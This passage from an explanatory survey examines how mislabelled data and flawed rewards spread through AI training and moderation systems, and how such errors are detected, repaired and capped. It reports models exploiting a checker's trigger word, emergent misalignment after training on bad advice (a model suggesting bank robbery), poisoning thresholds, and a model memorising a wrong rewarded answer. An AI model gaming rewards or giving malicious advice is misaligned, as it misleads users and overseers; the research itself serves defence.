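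The effect compounds as training continues. If each round doubled the odds of the feature appearing, its share of answers would grow from 2% to about 40% after five rounds and 95% after ten. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which slows this growth.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of mistaken automatic rewards. They concluded that the damage depends less on how often the reward is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger caused the error only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

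Random errors are easier to tolerate. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate *ρ*⁺ and rejects right ones at rate *ρ*⁻, independently of anything else about the answer, the training signal shrinks by the factor

*J* = 1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻

Flipping 40% of rewards at random leaves a *J* of 0.2, so learning continues at a fifth of its normal strength. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, a Qwen2.5 model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, against 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed, which makes *J* zero, the model did not learn. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, which the formula does not predict.

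Random and systematic errors differ here as they did with classifiers, but reinforcement learning adds another way for systematic errors to spread. A classifier that mislabels one style of cartoon makes that mistake only when someone posts such a cartoon, but a model in training can produce the misjudged kind of answer itself, and does so more often when those answers are rewarded.

### The goblin case

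OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's commercial models developed a harmless habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found the increases while checking user complaints about an overfamiliar tone, because a safety researcher who had seen a few of the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

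The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions were to use playful language, which explained part of the difference.

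The rest came from training. OpenAI compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage measures how consistent the preference was, but not how much the words raised the score.

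The developers applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common with those instructions, their use also rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other.

The habit also entered later training data. Developers use model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. Rewarded answers mentioned the creatures, so the model wrote more answers that did, and some of those became fine-tuning examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

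GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its responses mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4's did. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward.

The source was a flawed reward signal, which OpenAI did not trace to any single human label. OpenAI did not explain how it built the signal, so the preference for creatures may have come from human comparisons, an AI judge's instructions or something else. A single flipped pair in a large dataset would probably not produce such a consistent preference. The case is more useful as evidence of what happens after a reward goes wrong, because an undeserved bonus for one kind of answer could spread the same way whatever its origin.

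### Reinforcement learning on a single maths problem

The closest test of one wrong label comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no reward model. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored answer, which serves as the label, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on one problem about the force of wind on a sail. They copied the problem 128 times to fill each training batch, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 attempts per step.

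The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the label in the dataset was 12.8. The researchers trained the model with that label and then tried three others. They tested each version on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and on the harder AIME 2024 competition.

| Stored answer | Did the model learn to give it? | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 36.0% | 6.7% |
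| 12.8 (original, slightly wrong) | Yes | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 4 (wrong) | Yes | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| An absurdly large number | No | 64.4% | 9.6% |

The small error in the original label did no visible harm. Labeling the answer as 4 did more harm than using the absurd number, though both are plainly wrong. The model occasionally answered 4 before training, so some attempts earned a reward and training could reinforce the reasoning behind them. It never guessed the absurd number, so every attempt got zero reward and the model learned nothing from that label.

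Every trained version beat the untrained model, even those trained on wrong labels, but the untrained model often lost marks by not putting its final answer in the required format. A better baseline for judging the labels is the 65.4% the model scored when Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded it just for using the format, whatever the answer. Training on the absurd label gave about the same score, while the label 4 gave 57.0% at the best point in its run, about 8 points below the baseline.

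One problem in the wider dataset had a wrong stored answer that the model almost never produced. Training on that problem alone gave a score of 54.0%, while most of the other problems tested gave at least 64%. The wrong label may not be the reason for the lower score, because training on a correctly labelled problem that was too hard for the model gave only 45.0%. The model hardly ever earned a reward on either problem.

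A single label mattered so much in these tests because it determined every reward. Its effect should shrink when the model trains on more problems. The researchers also trained the model on 1,209 problems after replacing some of the stored answers with random wrong ones, usually by adding or subtracting a small number.

| Training set | MATH500 | Average over six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,209 problems, no labels altered | 73.6% | 35.9% |
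| 1,209 problems, 60% random wrong labels | 71.8% | 34.6% |
| 1,209 problems, 90% random wrong labels | 67.8% | 31.2% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for format only | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| The sail problem alone | 72.8% | 35.0% |

With 60% of the labels wrong, the model kept about four-fifths of the average gain beyond what the format reward gave. With 90% wrong, it kept about a third. Although about 120 of its labels were still correct, it did worse than the model trained on the sail problem alone. Each random wrong label probably does little harm because the model rarely gives that exact answer, so most of these labels produce no reward.

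Wrong stored answers also occur in the training of commercial models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes one. The correct answer to a problem about the area of a triangle was 24, but training had given a higher reward for 48. In a later attempt, the model repeatedly calculated 24, wrote 48, corrected itself and wrote 48 again. Its final answer was 48.

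Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems whose reward label was wrong. Its researchers traced the answer through the model's internal activity and found that a feature promoting "48" was already active while the model read the problem. This suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer but could still work out the right one. Anthropic did not see answer thrashing in ordinary pilot use, and the system card does not report that the wrong answer affected other geometry problems.

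### Gains that do not depend on the label

Later research has questioned how far results on Qwen models apply to other models. Wang, Yang and colleagues had already found much smaller gains with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on the sail problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it to only 43.2%, so one problem was again as good as the full set. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists training on a single example among several methods that give large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and weaker ones on Llama and OLMo models.

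According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH500 with random rewards that had nothing to do with the answers. Correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen models' gains mainly to test problems in their original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On a new test that could not have been in the models' training data, only correct rewards gave consistent improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also gained from incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. It argues that training made Qwen3-8B retrieve memorised answers.

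Others point to the training method. GRPO clips (limits) how far each step can change the model, which may strengthen the model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes an explanation based on clipping and on how varied the model's answers are. It also notes that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to prompt format, which can shift the starting score that researchers measure gains from. The dispute remains open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

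Tests on these models can therefore make wrong labels look harmless. If much of the gain would appear with any reward, replacing right labels with wrong ones removes only the rest of the gain. This problem affects most of the evidence, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a dataset in which Shao and colleagues had used a model's supposedly incorrect answers as labels. At least 16% of those labels were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed the problems with correct labels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769.

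When every label was truly wrong, the model scored 8 to 10 points lower than with correct labels, and no better than with a reward for format alone. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Five modifications of GRPO, including some meant to correct for wrong rewards, did not prevent the drop.

These wrong labels came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so they were mistakes it was already inclined to make, like the answer 4 in the sail problem. During training, the model earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the worse run was going better.

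They also tested ordinary human mistakes, using 600 examples from BIRD, a public dataset for turning questions into database queries. Two people checked and corrected each example, and they found errors in 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the original labels gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. This is probably the most relevant figure for an oversight pipeline, because people made these mistakes without researchers choosing the pattern, though few projects will have labels this bad.

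### Collapse under majority-vote labels

When correct answers are too expensive to collect, developers can have the model create its own labels. The model attempts a problem several times, and its most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label used to assign rewards.

This can work well at first. In one set of runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose all ten of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong, and the most common answer appears three times. That answer becomes the label, so those three attempts get an undeserved reward, but the other seven correctly get none. Training then makes the majority answer more common, and once nine of the ten attempts give it, nine of the ten rewards are wrong.

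*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When the models were trained on majority-vote labels, their performance on maths problems improved and then fell sharply. The labels' accuracy had been falling continuously before the drop. When the researchers excluded only the wrong labels from training, performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that those labels caused the collapse.

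Collapse can be hard to notice from inside the pipeline because the model's answers increasingly match one another. In another case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the accuracy of the model's attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its measured reward rose.

Wrong pseudo-labels do unequal amounts of damage. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the damage from each one by calculating the advantages of a group of answers twice, once with the true label and once with the pseudo-label, and taking the distance between the two lists:

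gap = √(Σ(*A*ᵢ − *Ã*ᵢ)²)

*A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *i* under the true label, and *Ã*ᵢ is its advantage under the pseudo-label. In the triangle problem, suppose five of eight attempts answer 48, two correctly answer 24 and one gives something else. The majority answer, 48, becomes the pseudo-label. Each attempt that answered 24 would have an advantage of 1.73 under the true label but has −1.29 under the pseudo-label. The gap for the whole group is about 5.3. Now suppose only two attempts agree on 48 and none gives the correct answer. The true label would give every attempt an advantage of zero, and the gap is about 2.8. By this measure, a wrong label does more damage when it trains the model away from a correct answer it was already giving.

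The researchers then allowed true labels for 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing them. Random selection and selection by the largest gap both kept the majority-vote labels for the other 80%. Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so selecting by it isn't usable in practice. Their own method, CARE, predicts the gap from the model's attempts and also discards many problems whose pseudo-labels look unreliable.

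| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Each figure is a method's average score on six maths tests at its best point during training, so the figures understate how far the collapsing models eventually fell.

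True labels for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference. CARE came much closer to full supervision with the same number of true labels, but its choice of problems explains only part of this. Selecting by the actual gap did less well than CARE, which suggests that discarding doubtful pseudo-labels mattered at least as much. In support of this, random selection and the other simple methods gave better results when the model trained only on the true labels, without the pseudo-labels that made up the other four-fifths of the data.

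### How many wrong examples change a model's general behaviour

One label could dominate training on the sail problem because it was the only one. In experiments so far, changing a model's general behavior has taken far more wrong examples, usually hundreds or thousands that were all wrong in a similar way.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

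The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with an AI grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became more misaligned as training continued. A grader that consistently rewards wrong answers can therefore have broad effects, even though it gives the model no examples of bad behaviour to imitate.

The researchers kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong ones to find how much wrong data leads to misaligned answers. These answers appeared when 25% of the health advice, or about 1,500 examples, was subtly wrong. With code, they appeared at 75%, or about 4,500 examples. The researchers caution that these are not lower limits, since deliberately poisoning much smaller shares of the data changed models' behaviour in earlier research.

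The researchers had identified an internal feature that is active on text by morally questionable characters and strongly controls the misaligned behaviour. This feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were wrong, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of career advice, all of them bad. About 45% of the model's answers to the test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, had roughly the same effect, while 1% was not enough. The smaller sets also contained no correct examples, so the 5% figure is not evidence of a much lower threshold for the share of wrong examples in a dataset.

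| Model and training data | Wrong examples | Correct examples | Misaligned answers in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, health advice or code | 300 | 5,700 | None |
| GPT-4o, health advice | 1,500 | 4,500 | Some |
| GPT-4o, code | 4,500 | 1,500 | Some |
| OLMo 3 7B, bad advice only | 59 | 0 | Few |
| OLMo 3 7B, bad advice only | 295 | 0 | About as many as with all 5,900 |

About 300 wrong examples had a large effect on their own but no measurable effect when mixed with 5,700 correct ones. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it agrees with the results for classifiers and AI judges, where nearby correct labels limited the damage from wrong ones.

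The result for 1% may also reflect how briefly the model trained. With 16 examples per step, 59 examples give only four steps, and Paulo and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first ten. When they repeated the same examples to match the full number of steps, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment that the whole dataset did, while the least influential 1% hardly increased misalignment. A few dozen wrong examples can therefore be enough to misalign a model if they are highly influential, training repeats them many times and no other examples contradict them.

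Paulo and colleagues chose these examples by estimating their influence with a method similar to the influence function described earlier. Removing a random 20% of the data left the misalignment rate near 45%. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers found no convincing explanation of what made an example influential. Overconfident or clearly wrong answers tended to have more influence, but the relationship was only moderate, so an auditor could not reliably pick out the most influential examples by reading them.

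The thresholds of 25% and 75% may also be too high, because ordinary test questions can miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that mixing benign data with harmful data can hide the problem until a prompt resembles the harmful examples. One of the mixtures it tests contained 20% harmful fish recipes. In models trained on mixtures with insecure code, misaligned answers to prompts with coding instructions became more common as the share of insecure code increased. On some individual questions, though, they were most common at an intermediate share or appeared suddenly above a certain level, so a safe result at one share of wrong data does not guarantee the same at a slightly higher share.

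## Finding a wrong label and undoing its effects

Automatic detectors look for labels that conflict with other evidence, such as the labels on similar items, a model's predictions or the results of users' appeals. They rank labels by how suspicious they are, and people review the top of the list. Most of these methods work best on an isolated wrong label, because once software has copied the mistake, the copies count as evidence that the original label is correct.

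### Disagreement with neighbours

A neighbour check compares each label with the labels on the most similar items. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) describes a version for text, which measures how similar two texts are using the internal representations of a model trained on the suspect data. For each training text, software finds the most similar texts in a separate set of 1,000, whose labels the researchers left unaltered. The training text's label is suspicious if only a low share of those texts have the same label.

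They tested the check by giving 5% of the training texts wrong labels in three different ways.

| Pattern of wrong labels | Detection accuracy, web search snippets | Detection accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.3% | 65.0% |
| Always the same wrong class for a given true class | 86.7% | 67.8% |
| Concentrated in clusters of similar texts | 47.6% | 55.6% |

The clustered errors were the hardest to find, even though the comparison labels were unaltered. This is probably because the model measuring similarity had been trained on the wrong labels and had learned to treat the mislabelled cluster as part of the wrong class. When Dang and colleagues replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained on those labels, accuracy was usually lower, but clustering no longer consistently reduced it. With 20% of the snippets mislabelled, Llama scored 71.4% on random errors and 79.8%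 on clustered ones, while the original model scored 93.1% and 79.5%.

A neighbour check therefore needs a measure of similarity that the wrong labels have not distorted, and enough independently labelled neighbours. It misses mistakes on unusual items, which have no close neighbours, and can raise false alarms about rare items with correct labels. Neighbours can also help check labels more complex than simple categories. *LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) used them to find wrong captions on images, and beat 12 other methods by over 3% across eight datasets.

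### Confident learning

Another approach compares each label with a model's prediction. The obvious rule would flag every item where the two differ, but models are often more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, therefore give each class its own threshold:

*t*ⱼ = average of *p*(*j*) over the items that people labelled *j*

Here *p*(*j*) is the model's probability that an item belongs to class *j*. An item labelled *i* counts as a probable *j* if its *p*(*j*) is at least the threshold *t*ⱼ. If it meets the threshold for several classes, it counts towards the most probable one.

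Suppose people have labelled ten posts, and a model that did not train on them gives these probabilities:

| Human label | Probability of "violation" for each post | Average confidence in the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90%, 90%, 80%, 80%, 10% | 70% |
| Harmless | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% | 80% |

The thresholds are 70% for "violation" and 80% for "harmless". The last post in the first row has a 90% probability of being harmless, so it counts as a probable error. The last post in the second row reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count.

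| Human label | Counted as violation | Counted as harmless | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The method then scales each row to match the number of labels in it, which gives an estimate of one wrong label in ten.

The model must not have trained on the item it is checking, because it could have memorised the wrong label. Developers usually split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. Northcutt and colleagues also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. If reviewers consistently misread one style of cartoon, the model will learn their misreading and predict the same wrong labels. Some of the conflicts the method finds come from problems with the categories. In ImageNet, it estimated that 645 images of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes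 missiles.

Confident learning did no better than chance on one difficult set of real mistakes. That set comes from *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 16,577 skin disease photographs whose original labels came from captions in online atlases. Medical crowd workers checked each diagnosis and judged 32% of them clearly wrong.

The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one (AUROC). Guessing would score 50%, confident learning scored 48.1%, and the best method, which compares images using features learned without labels, scored 58.3%. Among the 100 labels each method ranked most suspicious, at most 35 were wrong, compared with about 32 in a random 100.

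The benchmark's own answers may be part of the problem. Three dermatologists who checked a sample agreed only moderately about which labels were wrong (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and their majority matched the crowd's verdict in 67% of cases. The sample probably contained more doubtful cases than the full dataset, because Gröger and colleagues drew equally from cases where the crowd was certain and those where it was split. Still, a detector is unlikely to find errors that specialists cannot agree on.

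### Loss during training

A network usually fits labels that match those on many similar items before it fits isolated mistakes. Developers can therefore record the loss on each item during training and flag those where it stays high. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that gives the better answer a 90% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.11 if the label is correct and 2.30 if it was flipped. Developers have to measure the loss early enough, because a large network eventually memorises most wrong labels and their loss falls too.

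This method also did badly on real errors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known datasets in which people had drawn boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians. At least 11 annotators judged each object. Most of the errors they found in the original labels were objects that nobody had marked. In the COCO dataset, they found 16,219 missing boxes and only 254 wrong classes.

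The loss-based detector found 14% to 41% of the errors, depending on the dataset, and 7% to 21% of what it flagged was a real error. A much simpler method did better on all four datasets. It listed objects a model had detected but no original label covered, starting with those the model was most confident about. The loss-based detector had to use a different underlying model, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But Penquitt and colleagues found that all the specialised detectors they tried performed poorly, although such methods had done well on artificial errors.

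High loss can also mean that an item is hard. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often each explanation was correct, using 50,000 ImageNet images that other researchers had relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% of those that 66 classifiers all got wrong.

Requiring all 66 models to disagree with the human label makes the list more accurate but much shorter. Based on Guo's figures, this strict list contains about a fifth of all the wrong labels, while the list from the single classifier contains over 60%. For each wrong label missing from the strict list, at least one of the 66 models gave the same wrong answer as the human label. Some of these matches may be chance, but the models had also trained on ImageNet's labels and could have learned the same mistakes.

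### Influence on a trusted set

The influence functions described earlier can also find harmful labels. An auditor collects a small set of trusted examples and looks for training labels that increase the model's loss on those examples.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried this on reward models trained with 15,000 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels (about 980 pairs) to favour longer answers. In another, they flipped 4.17% (about 630) to favour answers that flattered or agreed with the user. The trusted sets contained 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was helpful and short, and 171 in which it was helpful and not flattering.

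The method had an AUROC of 0.80 for the length errors and 0.711 for the flattery errors, while other detectors that gave each pair a score reached about 0.6. Min and colleagues also asked two language models which answer was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence method's detection rate was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's for length and 14.8% higher for flattery. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so a current model might do better.

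They then applied the method to the original dataset, without flipping any labels. People reviewed the 100 pairs that the method rated most harmful and 100 random pairs.

| Reviewers' verdict | 100 most harmful pairs | 100 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Label correct | 38 | 69 |
| Answers about equally good | 15 | 18 |

A reviewer working through the flagged list would therefore find wrong labels more than three times as fast. But a program that flipped every flagged label would have fixed 47 wrong labels and made 38 correct ones wrong.

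The main requirement is a suitable trusted set. As few as 50 pairs could be enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The AUROC fell to 0.620 when the trusted pairs came from a different dataset. The trusted pairs also determine which errors the method can find, so a set of short, helpful answers is good for exposing a bias towards length but may be little help in finding mistakes about medicines. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. For 100,000 pairs, preparing the data took 11.1 hours on the researchers' hardware, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds.

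### Successful appeals

Appeals provide evidence from people who saw the decision and thought it was wrong. To use that evidence, a platform needs to link each successful appeal to the label behind the decision. When 210 of 215 appeals succeed, as with the Colombian police cartoon, those links point clearly to one bank entry.

Evidence from appeals arrives late. If 1% of affected users appeal, 98% of those appeals succeed, and the platform rechecks a label after five successful appeals, the label will have caused about 510 wrong removals before the recheck. If 10% appeal, it will have caused about 51. A label that affects few users may never trigger a recheck.

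Appeals also miss violations that a reviewer wrongly labelled harmless, because a user whose post stays up has no reason to appeal. Platforms need reports from other users to find these mistakes. In AI training, the people affected usually have no particular decision to appeal. A user who gets a bad answer can complain about it but cannot know that a preference label contributed.

### How copies hide a mistake

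Suppose again that a platform has 11 near-identical copies of a harmless cartoon. In one case, people label each copy separately and one person makes a mistake. In the other, one person mislabels one copy and software copies that label to the other ten. The table shows the results the detectors would give for the wrong human label in each case. It uses the kernel example and, for the loss, a simple model that learns the proportion of each label in the group.

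| Check | One wrong label, ten correct ones | One wrong label, ten copies of it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that have the same label | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Prediction without this label (+1 harmless, −1 violation) | +0.99 | −0.99 |
| Loss on this label | 2.40 | about 0 |
| Change in the prediction for a similar item if this label is removed | 0.16 | less than 0.001 |

Every check points to the mistake in the first case but supports it in the second. If a person had separately given one of the ten copies the correct label, none of its neighbours would share that label and its loss would be 2.40, so the detectors would flag the only correct label in the group. Appeals are the exception, because they become more informative as a wrong label spreads and affects more people.

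Splitting the data before training, as confident learning requires, doesn't help if the split is random. With five parts, the chance that all ten copies land in the same part as the original is about one in ten million. So in nearly every split, the model that checks the original has trained on at least one of its copies.

Developers should run detectors on the original human labels, before any copying. To check a finished dataset, they should put all the copies of a label in the same part of the split. Both approaches require provenance, a record of which human label each later decision or training example came from.

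Tracking provenance for a bank can be as simple as storing the entry's identifier with each decision it causes. A useful record of the human label would include who made it, when, under which version of the rule, and whether the labeller could see earlier votes. AI judges are harder to track because a single verdict may draw on several labelled examples, so the system needs to log which ones were in the prompt. Pseudo-labels can't be traced to a short list of sources, since the model learned from all its training data, but the developer can still record which version of the model made each label and which dataset it had trained on.

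Checking only the originals leaves fewer labels to compare. When people have labelled only one item of a kind, that item has no human-labelled neighbours, and its label's reach can also be greatest in these cases. A second person's independent judgment may then be the only good test. A platform can use provenance to help decide which labels to send to a second person. A label with a 5% chance of being wrong and a reach of 100,000 puts 5,000 decisions at risk on average, compared with 12 for a label with a 60% chance and a reach of 20.

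### Correcting what followed

Deleting a bank entry prevents further matches but leaves earlier decisions in place. In the cartoon case, a full correction would restore every removed copy, including those whose owners never appealed. It would also withdraw any penalties, since a platform may restrict an account after several violations. If developers had trained a classifier on the removals, they would need to correct its training data. Any other companies that had received the same hash would need to know about the mistake. YouTube, for example, automatically corrects past decisions when it removes a reference file by releasing the associated claims in bulk.

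Meta described its tools in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page last updated in June 2023. Alerts flag unusual rises in appeals across most of its banks. When staff confirm a mistake, they take the item out of the bank and, if it breaks no rule, add it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents later systems or reviewers from removing it again.

Meta also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses an entry so that staff can review it again after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals against it. The pause prevents new errors while the entry waits for review. In the cartoon case, that wait lasted at least a month. Another tool, the "hygiene sweep", was in early testing and would look for patterns in the causes of wrong matches.

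These measures did not apply everywhere. Meta had no single team in charge of all its banks and said it would introduce changes gradually. For some established banks, teams took up to 48 hours to pull out items with many appeals for possible review, but Meta gave no general deadline for finishing the process. Its response deals mainly with removing entries from banks and does not describe how it would find and restore posts whose owners had not appealed.

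Meta declined a recommendation to publish error rates for its banks under each policy, and said it would give no further updates on it. It argued that the figures could mislead because later steps may correct earlier errors. This is a fair point about how to interpret the figures but a weak reason to withhold them, since Meta could publish error rates both before and after later corrections. The later steps also failed to correct the error in the cartoon case, where Meta rejected the user's appeal.

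Correcting a trained model is harder than correcting a list. Developers can delete or change the suspect labels and retrain the model, but this doesn't always help. Dang and colleagues removed the 20% of snippets that their neighbour check rated most suspicious, or automatically relabelled them where the neighbours clearly agreed, then retrained the model.

| Pattern of wrong labels | Accuracy with no repair | After removing suspects | After relabelling suspects |
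|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.6% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
| Same wrong class for a given true class | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| Concentrated in clusters | 79.4% | 81.5% | 83.4% |

Repair helped most with clustered errors, which had also done the most damage. When errors were random, automatic relabelling made the model slightly worse. Most of the other detectors tested also lowered accuracy when used to remove random errors, probably because they discarded too many correct examples.

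OpenAI's effort to stop its models from mentioning goblins so often shows that the timing of a repair matters. The company retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and that model then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI says it also removed the reward that had favoured the words and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training, and employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

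OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex that suppressed mentions of goblins, but the habit remained in the trained model. The company also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction. An instruction like this is an adequate workaround for a harmless habit. It would be much less reassuring for a model that had learned to give dangerous medical advice, since the behaviour might return wherever the instruction was missing.

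The filter was possible because the mistake left searchable words in the data. A reward that favoured overconfident answers would leave no such words, so developers would depend more on records of where each example came from to find the affected ones.

### Caps and expiry dates

Detection and repair both happen after a label has spread. Platforms can also limit in advance how much any one label decides.

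A cap limits how many items a label can decide before a person has to review it again. With a cap of 1,000, one wrong label causes at most 1,000 wrong decisions between reviews. The main drawback is the extra human work. Ten million items need at least 10,000 human judgments with a cap of 1,000, and at least 100,000 with a cap of 100. If matching stops while a label waits for review, a correct label also misses new violations during that time.

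Reviewing a label at increasing intervals takes much less work. Suppose a wrong label would eventually cause a million wrong decisions, and a different reviewer checks it after the first 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. If each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of noticing the mistake, at most four extra reviews reduce the expected number of wrong decisions from a million to about 2,800. There is still a 0.16% chance that all four reviewers miss the mistake and all million decisions are wrong. That chance would be much higher if reviewers tended to miss the same mistakes.

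An expiry date limits how long a label stays in effect. If an entry matches 200 posts a day and expires after 90 days, it can cause at most 18,000 wrong decisions before someone renews it. A viral item can cause many wrong decisions within that period, so expiry works better alongside a cap. Expiry also requires repeated review. For a bank with a million entries that expire after a year, reviewers would have to renew about 2,700 a day, and for child sexual abuse material each renewal means that someone has to see the image again. Meta says it typically has "a set time period for removing content from banks", though it is unclear whether this refers to expiry or to a deadline for removing flagged entries.

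### Separate models that vote

Neither a cap nor an expiry date works directly on a trained model, because there is no separate list of the decisions each label affects. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits each label's effect by dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and letting the models vote. Each label appears in only one part, so changing it can change at most one vote.

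If the winning class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the result is certain to stay the same as long as the number of wrong labels is no more than

(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2, rounded down

The limit can be one lower if a tie would go to the runner-up. Suppose 51 models vote 40 to 11 that a post is harmless. The gap is 29, so changing any 14 training labels cannot reverse the decision. Even if each change switched one vote away from "harmless", "harmless" would still win 26 to 25.

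More models allow a larger gap, but each has fewer labels to learn from. Levine and Feizi lessened this drawback for images by letting every model use features learned without labels from the whole dataset. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

| Separate models | Accuracy of the vote | Wrong labels that cannot change a correct decision, for at least half the test images |
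|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
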